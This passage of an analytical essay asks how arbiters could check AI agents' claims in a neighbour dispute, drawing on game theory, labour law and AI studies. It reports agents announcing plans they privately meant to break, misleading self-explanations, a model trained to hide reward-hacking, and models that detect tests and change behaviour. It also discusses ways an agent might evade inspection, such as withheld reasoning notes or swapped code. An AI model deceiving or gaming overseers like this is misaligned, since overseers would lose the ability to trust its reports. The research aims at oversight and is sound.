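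Ana's agent also has a motive to mislead, which was missing from most of these experiments. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested agents in games where they could gain from a false statement. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of games such as splitting a restaurant bill equally, which rewards each diner for ordering the expensive dish. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted after hearing the other announcements. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

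The reliability of an agent's announcements depended on the game as much as on the model. When all five agents ran on the same model, Claude never deviated from its announcements in one game and deviated 61.9% of the time in another, while Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most deviations, more than 90% of them were already in the agents' private plans, so these agents had predicted their own conduct quite well but announced something else.

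GPT-5.2 behaved differently in a game where one player has to pay a cost or everyone loses. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements followed a plan to break them. It seems to have meant what it said and then done otherwise, either because it had misjudged itself or because the other announcements gave it a reason to change its mind. (Shi and colleagues caution that a private plan is itself generated text, so it may not show what actually drove the choice.)

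Agents can be wrong about themselves in simpler ways. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), a Claude model called a pair of moves cooperation, though they were defection under the game's rules. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things they have no means to do. Ana's agent might say in good faith that it would have run the machines at night, even though it had no authority to call in the night staff.

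A fine can make lying unprofitable, but it can't improve an agent's knowledge of itself. Honest mistakes by Ana's agent would discourage her from making proposals, just as an arbiter's wrong rulings would. With a fine of 1,000, she would do better to stop an honest agent from making proposals if it was wrong more than one time in eleven.

An agent's firm statements about its own conduct may carry little information even when they are mostly true. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents how committed they were to following their rules before testing them. A judge rated the commitment as strong or absolute in every run, but the agents broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. The promises were accurate for most runs but didn't help predict which runs would break the rules, because the agents that failed had promised just as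 firmly as the rest.

The gap can be much wider. *DelegationBench* (2026) used 48 scenarios in which an AI agent might reasonably ask its user before acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging a proposed action, but in only 4.2% when carrying out the task with tools. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the second version never mentioned permission and let the model choose its own action. Still, within each model, the scenarios in which it more often said "act" tended to be those in which it more often took the action, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. These are far higher than Blandfort and Pawar's 0.04, perhaps because the models were judging a specific action rather than a general description of a situation. An arbiter should therefore show the agent the actual orders and costs before asking what it would have done.

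### Asking for reasons and leaving the forecast to others

An agent that predicts its own conduct poorly might still give explanations that help others predict it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. For 7,000 pairs of cases, five other models then predicted what each would say about a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. Reading the explanation removed between 11% and 37% of the forecasters' errors, depending on the model. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

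This is some of the best evidence that a model's own account contains something an outsider can't supply. It supports asking Ana's agent why it would have run the machines, then having someone else predict whether it would. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five forecasters. Asked to choose between two groups of pedestrians, GPT-5.2 said it would stay on course because it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it swerved. GPT-5.2 gave this misleading explanation even though it had nothing to gain from a false reason, and Ana's agent might gain 400 from one.

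Outsiders can also train to predict an agent's conduct. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes trained forecasters that read a single record of a model's reasoning and predict whether the model would give the same answer again, and whether a change to the question would alter it. They did better than capable models that simply read the record. Their success depended on building each forecaster from the model it predicts, which again suggests that an outsider does best with a close relative of Ana's agent.

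No forecaster can predict everything an agent will do from its record alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows mathematically that two agents with different internal models of the world can behave identically in every situation so far and still act differently in a new one. Suppose Ana's agent has kept the machines off every night for a year. It may have done so for the neighbours' sake, or because no night's work would have been profitable. Both explanations fit the record, but they lead to opposite predictions for the first month with a full order book. Under the same analysis, an observer can sometimes rule out a decision without being able to predict which of the others the agent would take.

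### From short answers to a month of night work

Most of these tests cover a single word, a choice between two options or a short reply, whereas a baseline for Ana's agent covers a month of taking orders, booking staff, buying material and reacting to problems. The closest tests are the two in Blandfort and Pawar's set that measure whether agents break policy during multi-step tasks. Models differed most from one another on these two, so self-knowledge could have helped most there. On one of them, none of the fifteen forecasting methods achieved a correlation above 0.24, whether they consulted the model itself, an outsider or the other models' behaviour. This may be partly because the forecasters saw only how each task began, but anyone predicting Ana's month would also have to start from its first day.

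These results therefore give no good reason to prefer Ana's agent as the predictor on the grounds that it knows itself. They also don't show that Ben's delegate would predict any better over a month. When the agent has little choice, as with a full book, it hardly matters who predicts, because anyone with the documents can do it. If the book is half full and the agent has a real choice, an honest forecaster on either side should probably give odds instead of a yes or no.

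The experiments don't cover two further difficulties. First, by the time anyone asks, Ana's agent has already sent its message, and it has to predict what it would have done if it had never been able to send one. Ana might then have hired fewer night staff or looked harder for customers. Second, Ana makes the final decisions about what the workshop does, so even a model that could predict its own choices perfectly would still have to guess whether she would have overruled it. Her delivery driver might know more about that than any of the agents.

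Researchers could test part of this fairly easily by having agents run a simulated workshop for a month, letting only some of them send proposals to the neighbours, and asking both the agents and outsiders beforehand what the agents that couldn't send proposals would do. None of the studies above did this. The results would apply only to the agents in the simulation. Using them in a real dispute would mean running a copy of Ana's own agent, with her instructions and her order book, through a month in which it could not write to Ben.

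## Whether inspecting an agent's code can settle the prediction

A union can sometimes ask to see an employer's financial records, though it can't run a copy of the employer. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co* (1956). A union had asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour. The company replied that it was short of capital, had never paid a dividend, and would go out of business if it gave a raise of more than 2.5 cents. The union asked to send in an accountant, then asked for any records that would support these claims. The company refused, saying the union had no legal right to them.

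The National Labor Relations Board found that the company had not bargained in good faith, and the Court agreed that the Board could count the refusal against the company. The Court reasoned that a claim of inability to pay, if worth making, is "important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy". The Board had asked only for "reasonable proof", and the Court did not say that workers were entitled to evidence in every such case. Justice Frankfurter and two colleagues objected that the Board should have judged good faith from the whole course of the negotiations, not from a single refusal.

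Ana's agent makes a similar claim when it says the workshop would have run at night. But Truitt had to support its claim because it chose to make one, so an agent that demanded 400 without giving a reason might not have to prove anything. A rule for agents could prevent this by treating every such demand as a claim that the workshop would have run at night anyway.

An accountant could have checked Truitt's finances, but not how its managers would have reacted to a raise of 5 cents. With an AI agent, an inspector could also examine the decision-maker by reading its code, running a copy of it in a world where the proposal is impossible, or looking at its internal states and records.

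### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied agents with readable code since the 1980s, mostly using the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a version in which two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

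Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3, and neither can gain by switching, because the other program would then defect. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea to papers from 1984 and 1988 and calls this equilibrium brittle, since it depends on both players submitting exactly the same program.

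*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies more flexible programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two DUPOCs look as if they would get stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates. The researchers asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, and around 95% predicted defection.

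Two DUPOCs cooperate if the length limit is large enough, and two of the friendlier-looking CUPODs defect. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that would become true if somebody proved them. A short proof that both DUPOCs will cooperate would make them cooperate, and the theorem shows that such a proof must exist. The same reasoning shows that there is a proof that the CUPODs will defect.

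The students had the complete code, only a few lines long, and most of them still got the outcome wrong. Critch and colleagues could not determine what a DUPOC does against a CUPOD, and the problem stayed open until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) resolved it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The time available for inspection also matters. A CUPOD that can only consider proofs of up to 10 characters will cooperate with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than that. A hurried inspector could clear Ana's agent for the same reason.

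Critch and colleagues think human institutions could use the DUPOC logic. Suppose two organisations would each cooperate once they were sure of the other, and each has inspected the other's policies and staff. They could then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached, and the statement would lead both to cooperate without any penalties. Organisations that get along only because they don't understand each other could instead fall out after inspecting each other. DUPOCs also reward only cooperation that they can verify. If Ben's delegate worked like this, an honest agent whose code was too tangled to verify would get no deal.

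### Code that carries a threat

Being able to make binding commitments also helps extortionists. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

Program equilibrium has the same problem, because letting programs read each other's code doesn't determine which equilibrium results. Suppose Ana's book is empty, and she submits a program that keeps the machines off if Ben's program pays her 900 and runs them otherwise. Ben submits one that pays 900 only to that exact program. If Ben switches to refusing, he loses 1,000 instead of 900. If Ana switches to anything else, she loses the 900. Neither gains by switching, so this is a program equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium if Ana's program never runs the machines and Ben's never pays.

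By reading Ana's program, Ben's delegate would learn that the machines will run if he refuses, so the threat is credible. That does not show what the workshop would have done if Ana could never have asked for money. The code might include a line for that case, such as "if no deal is possible, run at night when the orders cover the wages". But a program written only to bargain might not, because its author never expected it to need one.

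### Language models as code readers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can predict behaviour from code. They gave models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, then ran the programs to check. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and still 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

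Newer models should do better, and even 88% would be good enough for an arbiter equally prone to wrongly clearing threats and wrongly condemning warnings. But those programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool an inspector. In a second experiment, language-model agents wrote programs for each other to read over ten rounds. Only the agents told to deceive made much use of feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead the reader, and they did not do substantially better than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round. After that, the agents relied more on their opponents' past behavior.

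Ana's agent would be much harder to read than a short script, because most of its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. Its written instructions are easier to read. If Ana had told it to ask for 400 and drop the matter if Ben refused, an inspector would have strong evidence of a bluff. More often, the instructions would be something like "keep the workshop profitable and stay on good terms with the street", which would leave the case of the half-full book as uncertain as before.

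### Running a copy

An inspector can run a program without understanding it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) makes this point about a program that decides how to act by simulating its opponent. This method works even when the opponent's code is hard to interpret.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble each make $25,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble takes $150,000 and she loses all her savings. Alice doesn't trust Bobble, so she declines and neither makes anything.

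Suppose Bobble shares enough code for Alice to run the AI in a sandbox at a cost of $7,000. In one equilibrium, Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time, the rate at which Alice's expected loss from blind trust equals the cost of checking. Alice makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000. If checking cost $3,500, Bobble would cheat only 3.5% of the time, but Alice would check just as often.

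Alice wants to know what the AI will do, but Ben can be hurt if his delegate learns the same about Ana's agent. Kovařík and colleagues show that when simulation is subsidised, so that the simulator always uses it, the simulated player in effect commits first and the simulator responds. Ana could therefore tell her agent to run the machines whenever Ben refuses to pay, and a delegate that saw this in its copy of her agent would pay. A delegate committed to refusing threats would avoid this, but the analysis assumes that the simulator always makes its best response to what it sees.

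To find the baseline, the inspector needs to put the copy in a world where it cannot make the proposal. If the machines stay off there, the threat was contrived, even if the real agent is now determined to carry it out.

### What the copy needs

For the result to mean anything, the copy needs all of the following:

- The same version of the model, with the same settings and tools.
- Ana's full instructions, including any that apply only when a negotiation fails.
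- The agent's memory from before it started planning the proposal. By the day before the message, it may already have booked night staff to make the threat believable.
- Ana's private data, such as the order book, wages and machine costs.
- A neighbour who is at home but cannot pay. If the inspector simply removed Ben, a considerate agent might run the machines because nobody was there to disturb.
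- No sign that it is in a test.

The last condition is difficult to meet because recent studies find that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested, and some change their behaviour when they notice. If Ana's agent noticed it was being tested, it would know that running the machines would clear her and that the loss of 50 would be imaginary. Kovařík and colleagues expect that hiding the difference between simulation and reality may become harder as agents grow more capable.

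The copy also needs a month of customers, suppliers and staff to deal with, and the inspector has to invent most of them. If the copy turns down an invented rush order, that is weak evidence of what the agent would have done with a real one. Ana, who could have overruled the agent at any point, isn't in the copy. Running the copy should still work better than the unaided forecasts, which did poorly on long tasks, because the copy makes its decisions in the right order and with the right information.

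If the agent's choices are partly random, a single run shows only one possible month. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies agents whose random choices a simulator cannot foresee. Suppose Ben would pay only if the chance of night work is above 0.4, and the machines run at night in 12 of 20 copies. The margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the true chance could still be just below 0.4. With 60 out of 100, the margin falls to about 10 points, and the whole range is above 0.4. Running that many copies would be easy for software, but it wouldn't correct a mistake in the invented world, since all 100 copies would share it.

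### Internal states and records

Inspectors can also look inside the model for signs of a hidden aim or a lie. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automatic graders that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed.

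In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it writes. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

An arbiter that missed 5% of Ana's lies and wrongly flagged 1% of her honest warnings would be better than any considered so far. But honest hard bargaining may look more like deception than ordinary conversation does, so the probe might wrongly flag far more than 1% of them. A probe also can't catch a sincere mistake. Ana could keep a false order book and let her agent believe it, and the agent would say "the book is full" without any inner sign of lying. A search for hidden aims might also find nothing,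 because wanting to make money for Ana is not a hidden aim.

The agent's planning notes could be more useful than its code. In some games in Shi and colleagues' experiments, agents had written most of their broken announcements into private plans beforehand. A note that reads "book empty, but tell him it's full" would almost settle the case. Notes without such an entry prove much less, because an agent that expects an inspection may not write its reasons down.

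### Proving that the inspected agent is the one at work

Ana could show the inspector an honest agent and use another one to negotiate. Kovařík and colleagues mention fake source code and code that somebody changes after sharing it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) also lists later changes as a problem for agents that commit themselves through code.

Attestation is a way to prove which software is running. It works as follows:

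1. The inspector computes a fingerprint of the software it has examined. This is a short string that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. When Ana's agent starts, secure hardware computes the fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The hardware signs that fingerprint with a secret key tied to the chip.
4. Ben's delegate checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

The fingerprint has to cover the instructions and tools as well as the model, or Ana could pair an approved model with a dishonest prompt. The signature also has to be attached to the message, because otherwise an approved agent could sit idle while another one wrote to Ben. If Ana rents her agent from a developer, she doesn't have the weights, so the developer would have to provide the attestation.

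Even then, attestation shows only which software ran. It says nothing about whether the order book that Ana gave it was genuine.

### Checking a secret without taking it away

Ana may be willing to prove that her book is full but not to show it to a neighbour. Inventors have a similar problem, since they can't sell an idea without describing it, and a buyer who has heard it no longer needs to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two sides' AI agents meet inside secure hardware. The inventor's agent reveals the idea there, and the investor's agent evaluates it and makes an offer within a budget. The hardware releases the idea and the payment together if both agents accept, and otherwise deletes the session.

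The hardware is not perfectly secure, so this protects secrets only up to a certain value. The authors suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, who would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each provider has a 50% chance of getting caught and would pay a penalty of 10,000. One provider alone would break even on a secret worth 10,000. If three had to act together, shared the proceeds equally, and all paid if anyone was caught, they would escape only one time in eight and would break even on a secret worth 210,000. A workshop's order book is probably worth less than that, so the protection looks sufficient here.

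Ana's agent could use the same arrangement to show the order book to Ben's delegate. The delegate would keep one fact, whether the book was full, and the hardware would erase the rest. But while an investor's agent can test whether an invention works, Ben's delegate can't tell a real order from a fake one just by reading it. Secure hardware keeps the book private but doesn't verify the orders, so they would need customers' signatures or a bank's confirmation that the customers' deposits had arrived.

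The records would also show Ben that night work earns Ana only 300, so he could offer 301 instead of 400. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses agents that can bind themselves to reveal private information only on certain conditions. It gives conditions under which such agents reach efficient outcomes without a third-party mediator, meaning that no other deal would have suited both sides better. Ana's agent could offer to disclose the book on condition that Ben's delegate had already committed to paying 400 if it was full, so that the delegate couldn't use the 300 figure to lower the offer.

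### One record against the whole code

Most of the uncertainty about Ana's machines comes from her orders, and very little comes from her agent. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* makes a related distinction between two problems, spending resources to learn what other players know and spending them to learn what they will do.

Suppose an inspector understood the agent's code well enough to be certain that the machines run exactly when the book is full. Without the book, the chance of night work would still be 0.3. Ben would refuse to pay and lose 300 a month on average, as he did before the inspection.

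Now suppose nobody has read the code, but the customers' bank has confirmed whether the book is full. Ben can then pay when it is full and refuse when it is empty, even if the agent makes the unprofitable choice in one month out of 20. This costs him an average of 155 a month: 120 in payments and 35 from the occasional unprofitable night work. Also being able to predict the agent perfectly when the book is empty would save him only some of that 35, since he would still have to choose between paying and losing sleep. The bank's confirmation is therefore worth much more to him than the whole code.

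The code matters more when the order book is half full and the agent has a real choice. It matters most when there are no records to check, as with the offer of the spare generator. A sensible inspector would start with the order book and run copies only if the book didn't settle the answer. The order book could still be misleading if Ana had changed her plans before the inspection.

### Letting Ben look, or only an arbiter

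Ben's delegate has the stronger reason to inspect carefully, and it can act on what it finds at once. But it could also use a copy of Ana's agent to bargain, making the copy hundreds of offers to find the lowest one it accepts, then making that offer to the real agent. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which this kind of access prevents a deal. Two people could start a profitable business together, and one would then keep her share in a password-protected account. If her partner can simulate her choice of password, he can steal the money. She expects this and never joins him, so both would be better off if simulation took too many resources to be practical.

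American labour law has faced the question of who should inspect confidential material. In 1979, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a union's demand for the aptitude tests that Detroit Edison used to select instrument technicians. The company opposed general disclosure, saying it would ruin the tests. Its lawyer told the Court that it had already supplied 146 sample questions and two validity studies, and had suggested giving the real tests to a psychologist of the union's choice. The Labor Board had instead ordered the company to give the tests directly to the union, which had to keep them secret.

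The earlier appeal opinion in *National Labor Relations Board v. The Detroit Edison Company* quotes a dissenting Board member, who pointed out that the union had no professional duty of secrecy. He did not see how the Board could enforce the condition. The Supreme Court set aside the Sixth Circuit's judgment, and the Sixth Circuit then refused to enforce the part of the order that sent the tests and answer sheets directly to the union.

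A promise by Ben's delegate to forget what it had seen would be just as hard to enforce outside secure hardware. An arbiter can have much wider access, because it has no use for Ana's lowest price and needs to report only whether the threat was contrived, but Ben has to trust it. The psychologist is a useful compromise, since the union would have chosen the expert but never held the tests. Ben could pick an accountant or an inspection program from an approved list, and Ana could require that it answer only one question.

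Duclaux and colleagues treat what each program can learn about the other as a design choice. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency sustained more cooperation. This result doesn't carry over directly to threats, where Ben can be worse off if he sees that Ana has committed her agent to running the machines. A designer who wanted to help Ben would reveal what the agent does when it cannot make a proposal and hide what it will do if he refuses.

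A refusal is more revealing when the question is narrower, whoever does the inspecting. Ana might have an honest reason not to show Ben the whole order book, but she has hardly any honest reason to refuse if the inspector will report only "full" or "not full". Ben's delegate can then treat a refusal much as the Labor Board treated Truitt's.

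## How to decide between competing predictions

Inspection will not always settle which prediction is right. Suppose next month's orders are still arriving when Ana's agent writes to Ben, so nobody knows whether the order book will be full. Ana's agent puts the chance that the workshop would have run at night at 0.9, and Ben's delegate puts it at 0.1. An arbiter who has read everything they sent puts it at 0.3.

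Suppose also that the ruling sets the price of quiet at 400 times the probability the arbiter chooses. If the true probability is 0.3 and each party privately knows this, any price between 90 and 300 suits them both.

| Ruling | Price of quiet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | Ana declines |
| 0.3 | 120 | Deal |
| 0.5 | 200 | Deal |
| 0.9 | 360 | Ben declines |

An inaccurate ruling therefore doesn't prevent a deal as long as it falls between 0.225 and 0.75. Within that range, a mistake only moves money from one neighbour to the other. If the ruling falls outside it, one of them refuses the deal, and the machines run if the orders come in.

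### Splitting the difference

The midpoint of the two claims is 0.5, so Ben would pay 200 instead of 120. He could accept that once, but an arbiter that always chose the midpoint would encourage more extreme claims. Each 0.1 that Ana's agent adds to its claim raises the price by 20, so it does best by claiming 1. Likewise, Ben's delegate does best by claiming 0. The arbiter would then rule 0.5 every month, whatever was in the order book. If Ben's delegate stayed honest while Ana's agent claimed 1, the midpoint would be 0.65 and Ben would pay 260.

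*Arbitrator Decision Making*, by Bazerman and Farber, found that human arbitrators split the difference less than their reputation suggests. They weighed the facts as well as the offers, and relied more on the facts when the offers were far apart. The offers still affected the awards, so a party could gain a little by exaggerating. For example, if an arbiter gave 80% weight to its own estimate of 0.3 and 20% to the midpoint of the two claims, Ana's agent could raise the ruling from 0.34 to 0.35 by claiming 1 instead of 0.9.

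An award can also look like a compromise when it isn't one. *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* explains that parties who can guess the arbitrator's view will place their offers on either side of it. If both agents expected a ruling of 0.3, they might claim 0.5 and 0.1, and the arbiter could rule 0.3, the midpoint, without looking at either claim.

### Making the arbiter choose one claim

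Under final-offer arbitration, the arbiter has to adopt one side's claim in full. Unions and employers sometimes use it for pay disputes, hoping that the fear of losing will lead each side to make a reasonable claim. With an estimate of 0.3, the arbiter would pick Ben's claim of 0.1, which is 0.2 away, over Ana's 0.9, which is 0.6 away. Ana would have won with any claim between 0.3 and 0.5.

Neither side knows the arbiter's estimate in advance, so each has to weigh a better result against a lower chance of getting it. Suppose they know only that the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and Ben's delegate claims 0.1. Ana's agent then faces these choices:

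| Ana's claim | Chance that it wins | Average ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.10 |

Her best claim is 0.5, and by the same reasoning Ben's best reply is 0.1 if he simply wants the lowest ruling. The method has therefore moderated the claims, which would have been 1 and 0 under splitting, but they are still as far apart as the arbiter's highest and lowest possible estimates. If the range of those estimates were half as wide, the gap between the claims would also halve.

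The drawback is that the arbiter can no longer choose 0.3, even if it is sure that 0.3 is right. If it chooses the 0.1 claimed by Ben's delegate, the price is 40, so Ana prefers to wait for her orders and Ben loses 300 on average instead of paying 120. A more far-sighted delegate would claim at least 0.225, so that Ana still had a reason to sell.

Most of the evidence concerns how often people settle before a hearing. Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) compared arbitration systems in an experiment that used the same distribution of "fair" awards for each. Disputes were at least as common under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration, where the arbitrator can choose any figure. *A comparison of conventional, final offer, and combined arbitration for dispute resolution* also tested a hybrid that should, in theory, make the two sides' offers converge. Disputes were most common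 under the hybrid and least common under conventional arbitration.

Records from real negotiations show the opposite pattern. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1987) reports much higher settlement rates under final-offer arbitration, though places that choose it may differ in other ways. The experiments are also a weaker guide to Ana and Ben, who have different information. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024), most of the experiments gave both sides the same information.

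Farber and colleagues also found that people settled more often when a dispute was expensive or its result uncertain. A cheap and predictable AI arbiter would remove both reasons to settle, so it would probably get many cases. For a dispute worth a few hundred a month, it seems better to let the arbiter set the figure itself and give little weight to the parties' claims.

### Who loses when evidence is missing

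A burden of proof determines in advance who loses when the arbiter has too little evidence to form an estimate it trusts. American employment law has a rule for deciding what somebody would have done anyway, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977).

Doyle, a teacher without tenure, called a radio station about his principal's memorandum on how teachers should dress, and the station broadcast the news. About a month later, the school board decided not to renew his contract. As examples of his lack of tact, the superintendent gave him the call and obscene gestures he had made in the cafeteria. The trial court held that the First Amendment protected the call. Because the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision, the court ordered the board to reinstate him with back pay.

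The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside, objecting that a teacher with a poor record could end up better off for having made a protected call than if he had "done nothing". Under the Court's test, Doyle first had to show that the Constitution protected his conduct and that the conduct was a motivating factor in the decision. The board then had to show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it would have made the same decision without the call. The justices sent the case back because they could not tell what the lower courts would have decided under this test. The trial judge had found that the board had independent reasons not to keep Doyle, but that might have meant only that the board could have let him go, and the test required proof that it would have.

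In the first step, Ben would have to show that Ana's agent demanded money and threatened noise if he refused. Ana would then have to show that the workshop would probably have run at night anyway. She would fail, because the chance of that is only 0.3. She would also lose if Ben had the burden of proof, because he could show a 0.7 chance that the machines would have stayed off. When the standard is "more likely than not", the burden matters only if the evidence is evenly balanced or so thin that the arbiter won't estimate a probability. It matters more under a stricter standard, such as a chance of at least 0.75, because neither side could meet that and whoever had the burden would lose.

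The best reason to place the burden of proof on Ana, the proposer, is that she has the records. Suppose that in the simpler months, when she already knows whether the book is full, she can prove a full book 80% of the time, but Ben can prove an empty one only 10% of the time.

| Who has to prove the baseline | Loss to Ben | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 156 | 42 |
| Ben | 372 | 0 |

Ben is much better off if Ana has the burden of proof. He then loses sleep in the months when her warning is true but she can't prove it, whereas if he had the burden, he would pay for nearly every empty threat.

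The joint losses favour the opposite rule, because an empty threat that succeeds only moves money between the two sides, while a true warning that fails causes noise. This leaves out what both sides would spend on making and resisting threats. The burden would also fall hardest on honest proposers whose businesses keep few records. If a bare accusation could make Ana open her books, a competitor could accuse her in order to read them.

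*Mt. Healthy* only partly supports putting the burden on Ana. An employee gets a job he would have lost if his employer can't prove a true reason, so the mistake benefits the person the rule is supposed to protect. If Ana can't prove a true warning, the mistake harms Ben, whom the rule is supposed to protect, by leaving him with a sleepless month. This is a reason to ask little of Ana, such as one bank confirmation, and to keep the first step as a filter. Ben could have to show that the workshop rarely runs at night before Ana had to produce anything.

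### What opposed advocates reveal

An arbiter doesn't have to find the evidence itself if the two sides will bring it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, examines when that works, assuming the parties can hide facts but cannot lie about them. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, every fact helps one side or the other, so somebody will want to reveal it. Competition can then make up for a decision-maker who knows little about the subject and isn't shrewd about the parties' motives.

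This works only if the side that a fact helps knows that fact. Ben's delegate would tell the arbiter about cancelled orders, but it has never seen them. Milgrom and Roberts find that in some settings competition works only alongside "a sophisticated skepticism". For example, if the arbiter asks for all changes to the order book since the first of the month and gets only additions, it should suspect that cancellations were left out.

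*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) instead examines who will search for the evidence. Suppose the arbiter hires one investigator to search for evidence on both sides and can reward them only according to the ruling. If the investigator finds equally strong points for Ana and Ben, the ruling is the same as if they had found nothing, so the arbiter can't easily pay for the search without also paying investigators who do nothing. Two advocates who are each paid for winning both have a reason to search. The drawback is that each will hide evidence that hurts its own side, and the arbiter has to hope that the other finds it.

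Ben's delegate is therefore useful for finding evidence even if its forecast of 0.1 is worthless. It can interview the other neighbours, count deliveries and ask the arbiter to demand particular records, and the arbiter can use this evidence while ignoring the forecast.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

Both theories assume that the judge understands the evidence, but Ana's and Ben's agents may be much more capable than the arbiter. AI safety researchers have studied this problem through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model chooses between them. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser (here, Ana's agent), who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

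In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 sessions of each kind. When a judge started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

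Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true (lower is better), was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific topics and stronger debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and the single adviser again made no significant difference. The best group method was a vote after the debate that gave more weight to confident judgments, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

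These are real improvements, but an arbiter that is equally prone to both mistakes has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to deter threats without also deterring warnings. Only the judges in the first experiment did that well, and they barely passed the threshold. The topics were deliberately hard, so an arbiter with access to an order book should do better. It could also decline to rule when unsure. In Carro's experiments, judgments made with at least 85% confidence after hearing the arguments were right 75% of the time, though they were only 27.6% of all judgments. The burden of proof could then decide the remaining cases.

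Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When Carro and colleagues planted no beliefs in the models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. The researchers also planted a false belief in one or two members of a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Making the panel agree on an answer reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Across panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. A tribunal of several models would do better if they voted separately.

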